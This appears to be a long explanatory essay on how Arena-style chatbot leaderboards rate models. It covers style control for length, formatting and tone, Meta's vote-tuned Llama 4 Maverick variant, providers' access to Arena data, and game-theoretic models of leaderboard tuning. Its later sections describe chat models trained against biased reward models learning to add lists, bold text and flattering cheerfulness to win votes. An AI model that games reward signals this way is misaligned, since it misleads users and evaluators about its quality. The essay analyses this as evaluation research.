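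Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the company sets the sampling probabilities. This is true only in a limited sense. Reweighting is meant to estimate the scores that an equal mix of all pairs would produce, and even with large samples it can do so only if every pair has some chance of being compared. A retired model is never compared with a new one, and reweighting can't make up for the missing votes.

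Reweighting pairs also does not change the prompts. In the simulation with Elm, weighting all six pairs equally would still give the order Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm, because Elm's three pairs would contain only results from the first task.

### Ratings that ignore repeated prompts

Suppose one model always wins on a test's ten coding prompts and its rival always wins on the ten essay prompts, so the two tie. If someone adds 30 copies of one coding prompt, the first model wins 40 out of 50, although the test contains no new information. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proposed a rating that such copies cannot change. Like the clone-proof method of Marris and colleagues, it is based on a game in which two players choose models and a third chooses a prompt.

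Two players choose models. The "king" gains when the king's model gives the better answer, and the "rebel" gains when the king loses. The rebel is also penalized for choosing the same model as the king. The player choosing prompts gains when the two answers clearly differ in quality.

At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A model's rating, which can be at most zero, again depends on how much a player, here the king, would lose by switching from the equilibrium strategy to that model.

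A game can have many equilibria, and the usual way of choosing one starts by spreading each player's weight evenly over its options. Copies can then affect the result again, because a player with one copy of prompt A and nine of prompt B would start with 90% of its weight on B. Liu and colleagues replaced this starting point with one that groups identical options, so that A and B each start with half the weight, however many copies there are.

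They tested the method on 17 models and 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Without added prompts, the new ranking was close to an ordinary Elo-type ranking, though a few models moved by one or two places. The team then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, the model's Elo rank had dropped sharply, but it stayed first under the new method even with 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though the ranking changed gradually when the added prompts were similar but not identical.

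The team also simulated developers who release whichever new model would get the highest rating. The models specialised in the skills that appeared most often in the prompts when rated by Elo, but improved across a wider range of skills under the equilibrium rating.

Whether repeated prompts should count only once depends on the purpose of the ranking. If thousands of people ask for help with emails, a company buying a model for office work may want each request to count. The equilibrium rating gives most weight to a small set of prompts that separate the strongest models, and those prompts may not represent everyday use.

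The method also needs many judgments, one for each combination of prompt and pair of models. Liu and colleagues expected it to be hard to scale beyond tens of models and tens of thousands of prompts. On Arena's text board, each prompt would need judgments on about 91,000 pairs, but a typical prompt has a human vote on only one of them. An AI judge would have to supply almost all the rest, and in the team's own test, the model used as the judge also came first.

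## How much do length, formatting and tone sway votes?

Longer answers win more battles on Arena, and answers with headings, lists or a cheerful tone also tend to do well. Part of a model's rank can therefore come from the style of its answers. In August 2024 Li and colleagues introduced style control, a change to the rating regression that estimates the effect of style separately from each model's strength.

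### The style-control regression

Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each feature of presentation:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B+\gamma_1z_1+\gamma_2z_2+\gamma_3z_3+\gamma_4z_4)}}.$$

Each $z$ measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each $\gamma$, called a style coefficient, is the weight the regression gives that feature. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together from the same votes. The four original features are the answer's length in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the number of headings, bold passages and list items it contains.

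A gap of 20 tokens hardly matters between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but it matters a great deal between answers of 20 and 40. Li and colleagues therefore used the relative difference,

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B},$$

which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. They then standardized it, so that a $z$ of 1 means one standard deviation of the differences found across battles. They treated the other three features in the same way, which makes the coefficients comparable.

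The original version of the post, LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, gives the results. Multiplying a coefficient by 174 converts it to Arena points.

| Feature | Coefficient | Points per standard deviation | Coefficient with length left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | – |
| List items | 0.031 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 3 | 0.056 |

Length matters far more than the other features. The last column also shows how much the features overlap. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that leaves out length attributes many of the same wins to lists.

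If a user asks for a bread recipe and model A answers in 600 tokens and model B in 300, with the same formatting, the relative difference in length is 300/900, or one third. It is one third whenever one answer is twice as long as the other. If the standard deviation of this measure is 0.3, which seems a reasonable guess for models of that period, A's answer is 1.11 standard deviations longer. That is worth 1.11 × 43, or 48 points, which gives A a 57% chance of winning if the models are equally strong. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the advantage would be 36 points. Both figures are larger than the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026, although the coefficient of 43 dates from 2024.

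The effect on a model's score depends on how its style typically differs from its opponents'. If its answers are typically 50% longer than theirs, the relative difference in length is 0.2, and style control lowers its score by about 29 points under the same assumption.

The style-control regression can't directly isolate how much a model gains from always writing long answers. If such a model wins often, the reason could be the length of its answers or their quality, and its estimated strength includes both effects. The length coefficient comes mostly from battles in which a model writes more or less than it usually does. Style control then assumes that length has the same effect on votes when a model always writes long answers.

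### What happened to the ranking

LMSYS also published the ranks with and without the controls. Several models could share a rank at the time, so four of these started in sixth place.

| Model | No controls | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
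| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before style control, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, ranked level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which puzzled users who found Claude much better in practice. Style control put Claude ahead of both, and on hard prompts it moved Claude from second to a tie for first. The post also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but the overall table ranks it sixth both with and without the full set of controls.

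Style control began as an optional view and later became the default, probably between April and late August 2025. In April, Arena still used "overall" for the ranking without style control. On 26 August, it announced in its changelog that the search board would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style seemed to work differently there, which implies that style control was already the default on other boards. The changelog starts on 14 July 2025 and has no entry for the switch itself.

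Style control appears to use the same features as in 2024. When LMArena released 140,000 conversations in July 2025, the data for style control consisted of counts of tokens and formatting elements, and LMArena reported that the coefficients had been fairly stable over the preceding months. The changelog lists no change to the style features up to late October 2026, and the two corrections that Arena added in May 2026 do not concern style. Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

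### Tone and emoji

By early 2025, newer models had become noticeably more effusive. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published that April, added tone and the number of emoji to the regression. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. One sample answer labelled very positive calls a trivia question about an actor's dog "a very specific and delightful question".

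Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggested that this came from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer the one that plays along.

A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 points, but most of that lead probably doesn't come from tone. The win rates compare answers from different models, and a cheerful answer may also be longer or come from a stronger model. The regression, which controls for length and model strength, gives much smaller estimates.

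| Feature | Coefficient | Coefficient without length and formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

If the tone variables are simple yes-or-no markers, moving from neutral to very positive adds 0.054, or about 9 points. If LMArena standardized them as it did length, the change adds perhaps twice that. The effect is still enough to move a model several places on a leaderboard with closely spaced scores. Emoji made almost no difference once the regression included tone.

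Controlling for tone, emoji, length and formatting together lowered the rankings of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of Anthropic's more restrained Claude 3.7. Cheerfulness alone does not explain these changes. The length coefficient was eight times as large as the one for a very positive tone, so a wordy model would have fallen substantially whatever its tone.

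LMArena planned to add sentiment control to every leaderboard category, but its changelog doesn't list that change. A cheerful tone therefore probably still helps a model in the default ranking.

### Two other leaderboards

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes differently. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

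OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini both ranked low on Scale's leaderboard. They often returned plain text when Scale called them through the API, and Scale displayed it unchanged. Controlling for formatting alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth among 13 models. Some of o3's poor result was therefore an accident of how Scale connected to it, since a user of OpenAI's own application might have seen the same model's answers neatly formatted.

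Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggested that people may associate a wait with careful thought, but warned that something it hadn't measured could explain the pattern. One possible explanation is that some models think through a problem before they answer, which takes time. Scale found that thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. When it controlled for loading time alone, the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 dropped from second place to seventh, but some of that drop could be due to the adjustment penalizing the model for thinking.

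The largest recent study comes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. Zilinskas works for Compar:IA. The team measured the text as it stood when the user voted, and included several linguistic features alongside the usual ones. The table shows how the odds of winning change when a feature increases by one standard deviation.

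| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27% | +19% | +11% |
| Headings | +22% | +9% | +7% |
| Lists | +17% | +7% | +2% |
| Length | – | – | +8% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +17% |

These figures use raw differences between answers, while Arena's use relative ones, so the two sets can't be compared directly. Still, the features rank in a different order. Bold text counts for more than length, and vocabulary variety, which Arena doesn't measure, counts for more than either. The team calculated variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, so that long answers would not score lower just for being long.

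The choice of style features to control for changes the ranking a great deal. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b down 19 places among 116 models, and adding length and language moved it down 48. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 was 47th without style control and first with it, while Mistral Medium went from second to 28th.

### Wrong answers against short ones

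All these results come from answers that models happened to write. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) instead had GPT-4 write flawed answers on purpose. They produced 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise. The answers were about 50 or 100 words long. Some contained invented names, wrong numbers or bad advice, and others had correct facts but spelling or grammar mistakes. In one answer with major errors, the advice for dealing with stress includes drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

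Workers hired online made 5,280 comparisons, and 20 people with at least a master's degree made another 200. Wu and Aji then calculated an Elo rating for each kind of answer, as if it were a model.

| Kind of answer | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
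| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The online workers rated answers with several major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which corresponds to winning 58% of the time. Each kind of answer appeared in 880 of their comparisons, so each rating has a standard error of about 12 points by the rough formula $347/\sqrt n$. The 55-point gap is therefore too large to be luck, though the 10-point gap between answers with major errors and those with bad grammar could easily be.

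Experts were much harder on major errors, rating answers that contained them 137 points below the short correct answers. Each kind of answer had only about 33 expert comparisons, so each rating is uncertain by around 60 points. Experts also preferred a long answer with one minor error to a short correct one, but the gap was too small to support a firm conclusion given this uncertainty.

Arena's voters may do better than these workers, because they ask their own questions and presumably care about the answers. But many ask because they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong number in a confident paragraph hard to spot. When Wu and Aji asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4's judgments improved but the online workers' judgments did not change significantly. Wu and Aji reported the same result at the COLING conference in 2025.

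### When length is part of the quality

A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a bias. A proof that includes every step is longer than one that skips half of them, and usually better. Li and colleagues, who introduced style control, noted that a model that explains its reasoning may give longer answers and also be right more often. Style control can't separate the effect of length on votes from the effect of what the extra words say, so it lowers a model's score for both.

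Refusals can cause the same problem. Suppose two equally strong models meet in 1,000 battles, and no voter cares about length. In 100 battles, one of the models gives a one-line refusal, and its opponent wins 90 times. In the other 900, the longer answer wins exactly half the time. The longer answer therefore wins 540 of the 1,000 battles. A regression that recorded only which answer was longer would give length a coefficient of $\ln(540/460)$, or 0.16, which is 28 points. Adjusting for length would then take those 28 points from a third model that always wrote more than its opponents and never refused, even though its length had won it no votes.

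There is also evidence that many people want long answers and know it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value in AI responses with the ratings they give. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, though the survey did not list it as something to value. Still, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, while only 7% asked for a shorter one. People who asked more often for brevity in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This link between requests and ratings suggests that the preference for length is not only a lapse of attention.

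In a more extreme case, *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated pairs of answers in which one was meant to be better, and that answer was longer in 99.3% of pairs. Human judges picked the answer meant to be better only 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer answer would have identified it far more often than they did. Subtracting the effect of length from data like these would remove most of what the ranking was supposed to measure.

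If style control removed mainly bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 with no controls, 0.70 with formatting controlled and 0.64 with everything controlled. Controlling for formatting also slightly lowered agreement with six other benchmarks. The drops from formatting control are small enough to be chance, but agreement did not improve. A more sensible-looking ranking is weak evidence that style control removes bias, because people already have opinions about which models should win.

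The check has two limits. Benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve hard problems, but someone might reasonably want style control for another reason, such as finding a model that doesn't ramble. The 38 models also didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the public leaderboard.

### What the controls leave in

Style control adjusts only for the features it measures. Anything else that wins votes still raises a model's controlled score, including a confident tone, flattery and, under the current default, cheerfulness. If opening every answer with a compliment gains a model 10 points, the controlled score includes all 10. A developer that wants votes can therefore shift its effort from the measured features to unmeasured ones, such as tables and capital letters.

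The correction can miss part of the effect of even the features it counts. Under the published formula, an answer with one heading and an answer with ten both have a relative difference of 1, the maximum, when compared with an answer that has none. If voters prefer ten headings to one, the correction does not remove the extra advantage.

A single coefficient also has to cover every kind of task. In an exploratory breakdown by Zilinskas and colleagues, code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% per standard deviation on coding prompts and lowered them by 6% on writing prompts. Averaged over all prompts, they had almost no effect. Bold text helped in most tasks but apparently not in translation, where there is little reason to emphasise anything. Its effect was also much smaller in multi-turn conversations (+7%) than in single exchanges (+30%), although users choose whether to continue,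 so the two groups may differ in other ways. Arena ran into the same difficulty when it removed style control from the default search ranking.

Correcting for the average effect of length can raise a model's score too much as well as lower it too much. Suppose a model's answers are as long as its opponents', and its developer cuts them in half. If the model loses 10 points' worth of votes as a result, its plain score falls by 10. Its controlled score rises by about 38, because the regression adds 48 points, the estimated average loss for answers that short. The increase may be a fair reward for concise writing, but it may also reward a model for leaving out something whose absence voters don't notice.

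### What a randomised experiment could settle

Arena's recorded battles can't show how much of the length coefficient comes from better content, because length and content quality vary together in them. A hundred million battles would let Arena estimate the coefficient almost exactly, but would not separate the two effects. That requires an experiment that changes the presentation, keeps the content fixed, and randomly assigns which version each voter sees.

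Formatting is the easiest of the three to test. Arena could show half the voters an answer with headings, bold text and lists, and show the other half the same words in plain paragraphs. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would be due to the formatting. By the 2024 coefficients, an answer one standard deviation richer in all three formatting features gains about 13 rating points, or just under 2 percentage points of win rate. Detecting a difference of 2 percentage points with 80% probability would take roughly 10,000 battles for each version, a small fraction of the 9.2 million votes on the text board.

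The formatting coefficients would be roughly right if the plain version did about as badly as the regression predicts. If it did just as well as the formatted version, the coefficients would reflect something else, such as the better organisation of answers with headings, and style control would have been removing credit for quality.

Tone would be nearly as easy to isolate, since a cheerful first sentence can be added or deleted without changing the rest of the answer. Length is much harder, because a shorter version has to leave something out, and a model asked to rewrite an answer may introduce mistakes or improve it. Independent readers would need to check that both versions make the same claims, so the experiment could only test length that comes from padding and repetition.

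*JudgmentBench* comes fairly close to such a test and has the same difficulty. Its researchers asked the original judges to compare the answer meant to be excellent, which they had already seen, with a new one generated to a longer target length. The researchers say the results don't separate a bias towards length from a response to quality, because the longer answers may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word count may change quality in other ways.

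LMSYS said in August 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Arena's changelog lists no such trials up to October 2026, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for one in September 2026.

Such a trial would also leave open why headings win votes, if they do. They might make an answer look thorough, or they might help people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved what people remembered from teaching materials and how well they could apply it. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenters could ask voters a question about the content after they had read it. If readers of the formatted version answered more accurately, there would be a good case for letting headings count towards a model's score.

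## What happens when developers train a model to win votes?

A provider that knows what voters like can train its model to produce more of it. Arena's prompts and votes are good training data for this, and some providers receive far more of them than others. The best-documented case of a model tuned for votes is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The public could not download the version that took second place on Arena in April 2025.

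### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick as an open-weight model on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave an Arena score of 1417, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. That score was for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download. *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), published by The Verge, reports that researchers then found a note in Meta's documentation that the experimental version was "optimized for conversationality".

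Two days after the launch, Arena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the board and said it was updating its policies. The Verge noted that Arena's rules had not explicitly forbidden the entry.

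The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoji in the published battles. When the leaderboard controlled for style, that version dropped from second place to fifth. The downloadable version then joined the leaderboard and ranked 32nd on 12 April. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* lists GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the older models ranked above it.

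A gap of 30 places can reflect a small difference in score, because many models on the board had nearly equal scores. But style control moved the experimental version by only three places, so length and formatting, as Arena measures them, probably explain only a small part of the gap. Tone may explain more, since the standard controls don't adjust for it. Meta had also tested 27 private variants and could pick one that voters liked. Some of the advantage may also have come from real skill at conversation.

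The downloadable version did respectably on other tests. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models that Epoch was tracking when it came out. Its worst results came from Fiction.live's test of long stories, where it scored 28.1% on texts of 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena's voters could not notice this weakness because Arena limited the length of prompts.

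Meta did not deny entering a special version. Its spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets. He said users saw uneven quality because hosting services were still adjusting their software.

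According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had got higher scores by running separate models on separate tests. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

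LeCun's account is probably second-hand. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* notes that he had said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama. His remark is also compatible with Al-Dahle's denial, since a team can pick a different model for each test without training any of them on the test questions.

The immediate problem for anyone choosing a model was that they couldn't use the one that had earned the score. "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on," Willison told The Verge. A leaderboard can solve that problem by requiring providers to enter the model they release. Providers can still tune the released model for votes, but to do that they need to know what voters ask and what they prefer.

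### How prompts and votes reach providers

When a battle includes a proprietary model, Arena sends the user's prompt to the provider's own servers, so the provider can collect every prompt its models answer. A laboratory whose open-weight model runs on another company's servers doesn't get this data automatically. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's policy at the time let such a laboratory request 20% of the data from its models' battles, including the votes. The laboratory could also use Arena's public datasets.

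Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many providers had a combined 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, which was 68 times the combined share of Allen AI, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley. These figures measure how much data the providers could have collected and are not evidence that any provider trained on it.

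The percentages also understate how many prompts the largest providers saw, because every prompt goes to two models. If Arena drew the two models independently, a provider with 19.2% of the places would take part in $1-0.808^2$, or 35%, of all battles, and OpenAI would take part in 37%.

A provider that enters dozens of private variants to find the best one also gets a much larger sample of what Arena's users want. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

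Old prompts can help a provider prepare its model because some of them recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025, or 9% including near-copies. Suppose that 7.3% of a month's battles use repeated prompts, and that preparation raises the model's win rate in those battles from 50% to 75%. Its overall win rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points, which is worth about 13 Arena points. That is probably close to an upper limit, since it assumes that the provider has seen all the repeated prompts and that preparation helps with every one of them.

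The other 93% of the prompts are useful too, because next month's users will ask about similar subjects in similar languages. A provider can give coding or Russian more weight in its training data if Arena's users ask for more of either. It can also generate artificial prompts that resemble real ones, so it may benefit from Arena's data without training on any user's prompt.

### An experiment with Arena data

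To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, each for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. The versions differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The other examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

The team then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's developers had selected from users' questions. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

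| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent lead over Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 points | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 point | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, and the first 30% of Arena data brought most of the gain. The paper's headline figure of 112% is the relative increase in win rate.

Arena objected that this gain was on ArenaHard, not on Arena. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions, and GPT-4o judges the answers instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That figure does not fully answer the objection, because it describes models that differ in many ways, from weak to strong. A model trained specifically on Arena-style data could improve much more on ArenaHard than with voters, especially if style affects GPT-4o's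 judgments more than people's.

So the 204-point improvement cannot be read as a gain in Arena score. The team could have measured any such gain directly by entering the three models on Arena, as it did with its Aya-Vision variants.

The experiment still shows that changing the training data, with no extra computing, can greatly improve a small model's results on Arena users' questions. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the jump from 23.5% to 42.7% is far larger than chance would explain. It is less clear that the data had to come from Arena, because the team did not train a version on ordinary conversations from another chat service, which might have worked nearly as well. A leading lab that already has millions of conversations from its own users would probably gain less than Cohere's small model did.

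The MMLU results fit the paper's claim that the gains were specific to Arena, but they are weak evidence for it. The score fell with 30% Arena data and mostly recovered with 70%, so it did not decline steadily as Arena data increased. MMLU also tests whether a model can pick the right option, and a model can learn to explain things much better without knowing any more facts. The flat scores rule out a broad gain in knowledge, but users outside Arena might still have liked the new answers better.

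### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Votes influence training most when a developer uses them to build a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict which answers they will like. The developer then trains the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned to give higher scores to answers with lists, the chat model will learn to write more lists.

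In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found signs of such tastes in a public set of about 50,000 Arena votes. Lists appeared in 38.8% of winning answers and 31.7% of losing ones, and bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. Like the style coefficients, these differences don't prove that style won the votes, because a better model may also happen to use more lists.

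The team ran a cleaner test on AI judges. It took answers that contained a feature such as bold text, made copies without it, and asked each judge to choose between the two. LMSYS had planned a similar trial for human voters. Across 200 pairs for each feature, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emoji 87% and with lists 76%. An unbiased judge would be near 50%. The result supports Arena's doubts about ArenaHard, although the judge in that experiment was a different model, GPT-4o.

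The researchers then measured how many examples it takes to teach a reward model this kind of preference. They started with 71,600 pairs of answers and removed every pair that contained the feature. They then added a small number of pairs in which the answers differed only in that feature, and labelled the version with the feature as better. The table shows how often the trained reward model preferred that version in new pairs.

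| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.7% | 88% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.14% is only about 100 pairs, and 0.7% is about 500. So few examples were enough partly because the feature was the only thing that could explain the label in each added pair, and no other pair in the data showed the opposite pattern. Real votes are much messier, so 500 ordinary votes for answers with lists would teach a reward model far less. But lists appear in about a third of all answers in the Arena data, so a developer who trains on Arena votes gives the reward model thousands of examples.

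When Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train chat models, the bias grew stronger. It grew most with methods that work in rounds, in which the chat model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the chat model learns from the scores. After one round with 20,000 prompts, the chat model's bias was about as strong as after a single pass through all 60,000, and further rounds increased it. Adding a list is easier than improving an answer's content, so a model trained to raise its score tends to learn to add lists first.

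A small bias in votes can have a large effect on how models write. In the 2024 style regression, which controlled for length, a one-standard-deviation increase in list items was associated with a gain of only about 5 Arena points. But training that slightly rewards lists thousands of times can produce a model that uses them in most of its answers.

Developers can remove much of a reward model's bias towards formatting. One method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and penalised any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The developers then used only the quality score. This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little or no loss of accuracy on a standard test of reward models. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists instead removed 57% of the data and made the reward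 model less accurate. However, a provider competing for votes has a reason to keep the bias if voters like lists too.

### Why the tuning does not stop

If every provider tunes its model for the leaderboard, they all spend money and the ranking may not change. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to study whether such a competition ever reaches a stable outcome. They studied fixed benchmarks, but providers on Arena face a similar choice.

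The players are the leaderboard's designer and a number of developers. Each developer $i$ has a model with a true capability $\theta_i$, which the developers know and the designer does not. The designer moves first and chooses an amount of test-specific tuning, $\Delta$, to give to every model before the test. On an ordinary leaderboard, $\Delta$ is zero. The developers see this choice and then decide, all at the same time, how much tuning $e_i$ to add at their own expense. A model's score, $v(\theta_i, \Delta+e_i)$, depends on its capability and its total tuning. Its developer's payoff is

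$$R_{\text{rank}(i)}-c(e_i),$$

where $R$ is the value of the place it reaches and $c$ is the cost of the tuning. The designer wants the ranking to match the true capabilities and wants to spend as little as possible.

This game may have no equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no developer would gain by changing only its own. For example, suppose first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and Alpha's model is slightly better than Beta's. If neither tunes, Beta can spend 2 to overtake Alpha and gain 6. Alpha then tunes a little to retake the lead, Beta tunes more, and so on until taking the lead would cost Beta more than 6. Beta then stops tuning. Alpha no longer needs to tune to stay ahead, so it stops too, and Beta can once again overtake it by spending 2.

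Chen and colleagues proved that this happens whenever overtaking is cheap. Let $e_r$ be the least tuning that would lift the model in place $r$ above the next one if nobody else added any. The game has an equilibrium only if

$$c(e_r)\ge R_{r-1}-R_r$$

for every place below first. In that equilibrium nobody tunes, and the models rank in order of true capability. If the condition fails for even one pair of neighbours, there is no equilibrium. The proof assumes that extra tuning helps less and less, that a better model scores higher with the same tuning, and that weaker models do not find it easier to catch up at higher scores.

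The condition looks hard to meet on a crowded board. In late November 2026, 6.3 points separated fifth place from tenth on Arena's text board, and a modest change in style could be worth that much. But the theorem only covers developers who each choose one fixed amount of tuning. It does not rule out a stable pattern in which they choose at random, like players of rock paper scissors. It also treats scores as exact, whereas luck affects every score on Arena. There, the chance of a higher rank rises gradually with more tuning, which may make the competition more stable than the theorem suggests.

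### The same tuning for every model

The designer can change these incentives by tuning every model on the same data before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, proposed this because benchmarks often rank models in contradictory orders, even when they are meant to measure similar skills. This happens partly because some models are better prepared for a particular test than others. In the game, shared tuning also helps by using up the easy gains, so a developer who wants to overtake a rival has to make the harder ones.

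Chen and colleagues estimated the size of this effect with five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on Winogrande, a test of which person or thing a pronoun refers to. They used model size as a stand-in for capability. Without shared tuning, one of the models needed only 18 extra training steps, or 144 examples, to overtake the next larger one. After 3,000 steps of shared tuning, it would take at least 384,668 extra steps to change the order.

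Catching up is hard because each further gain takes many more steps. In the curves that the team fitted, a model's performance (on a scale like that of Arena scores) rises with the logarithm of $1+e$, where $e$ is the number of steps. The first 18 steps multiply $1+e$ by 19. After 3,000 steps, a model needs about 54,000 more for the same gain. The larger models also learned more from each step, which makes catching up even harder.

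The figure of 384,668 is an extrapolation, since the team trained the models for only 3,000 steps. The exact number is less reliable than the broader conclusion that overtaking comes to require a great deal of training. The experiment also used a single family of models, and the authors say their theory leaves out noisy scores and uncertainty about rivals, among other things.

Arena would have trouble using this remedy. It cannot tune a proprietary model without the provider's permission, and most of the leading models are proprietary. It would also have to decide what to tune them for. If it trained every model on the same set of votes, each would learn to write the way voters like, and the remaining differences would reflect content more. But the public would then be rating versions that nobody can buy, which was Willison's complaint about Maverick. Style control makes a rougher adjustment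 for the same purpose after the votes are in, without changing the models.

### What the developers are competing for

Other games have different outcomes, mainly because their rewards for developers differ. An appendix to *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English and French language models, describes a game in which developers choose how much benchmark data to mix into their training. Each developer gains in proportion to how far it exceeds the others' average, minus penalties for using the data and for the risk that someone will notice.

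In this game, the other developers' choices affect a developer's payoff but not its best move. If the gain from using the data is smaller than the cost, nobody uses it. If the gain is large enough, everybody uses the same amount. The advantages then cancel out and all the developers bear the cost, but the outcome is stable because none can do better by stopping. By contrast, the developers in Chen and colleagues' game never settle.

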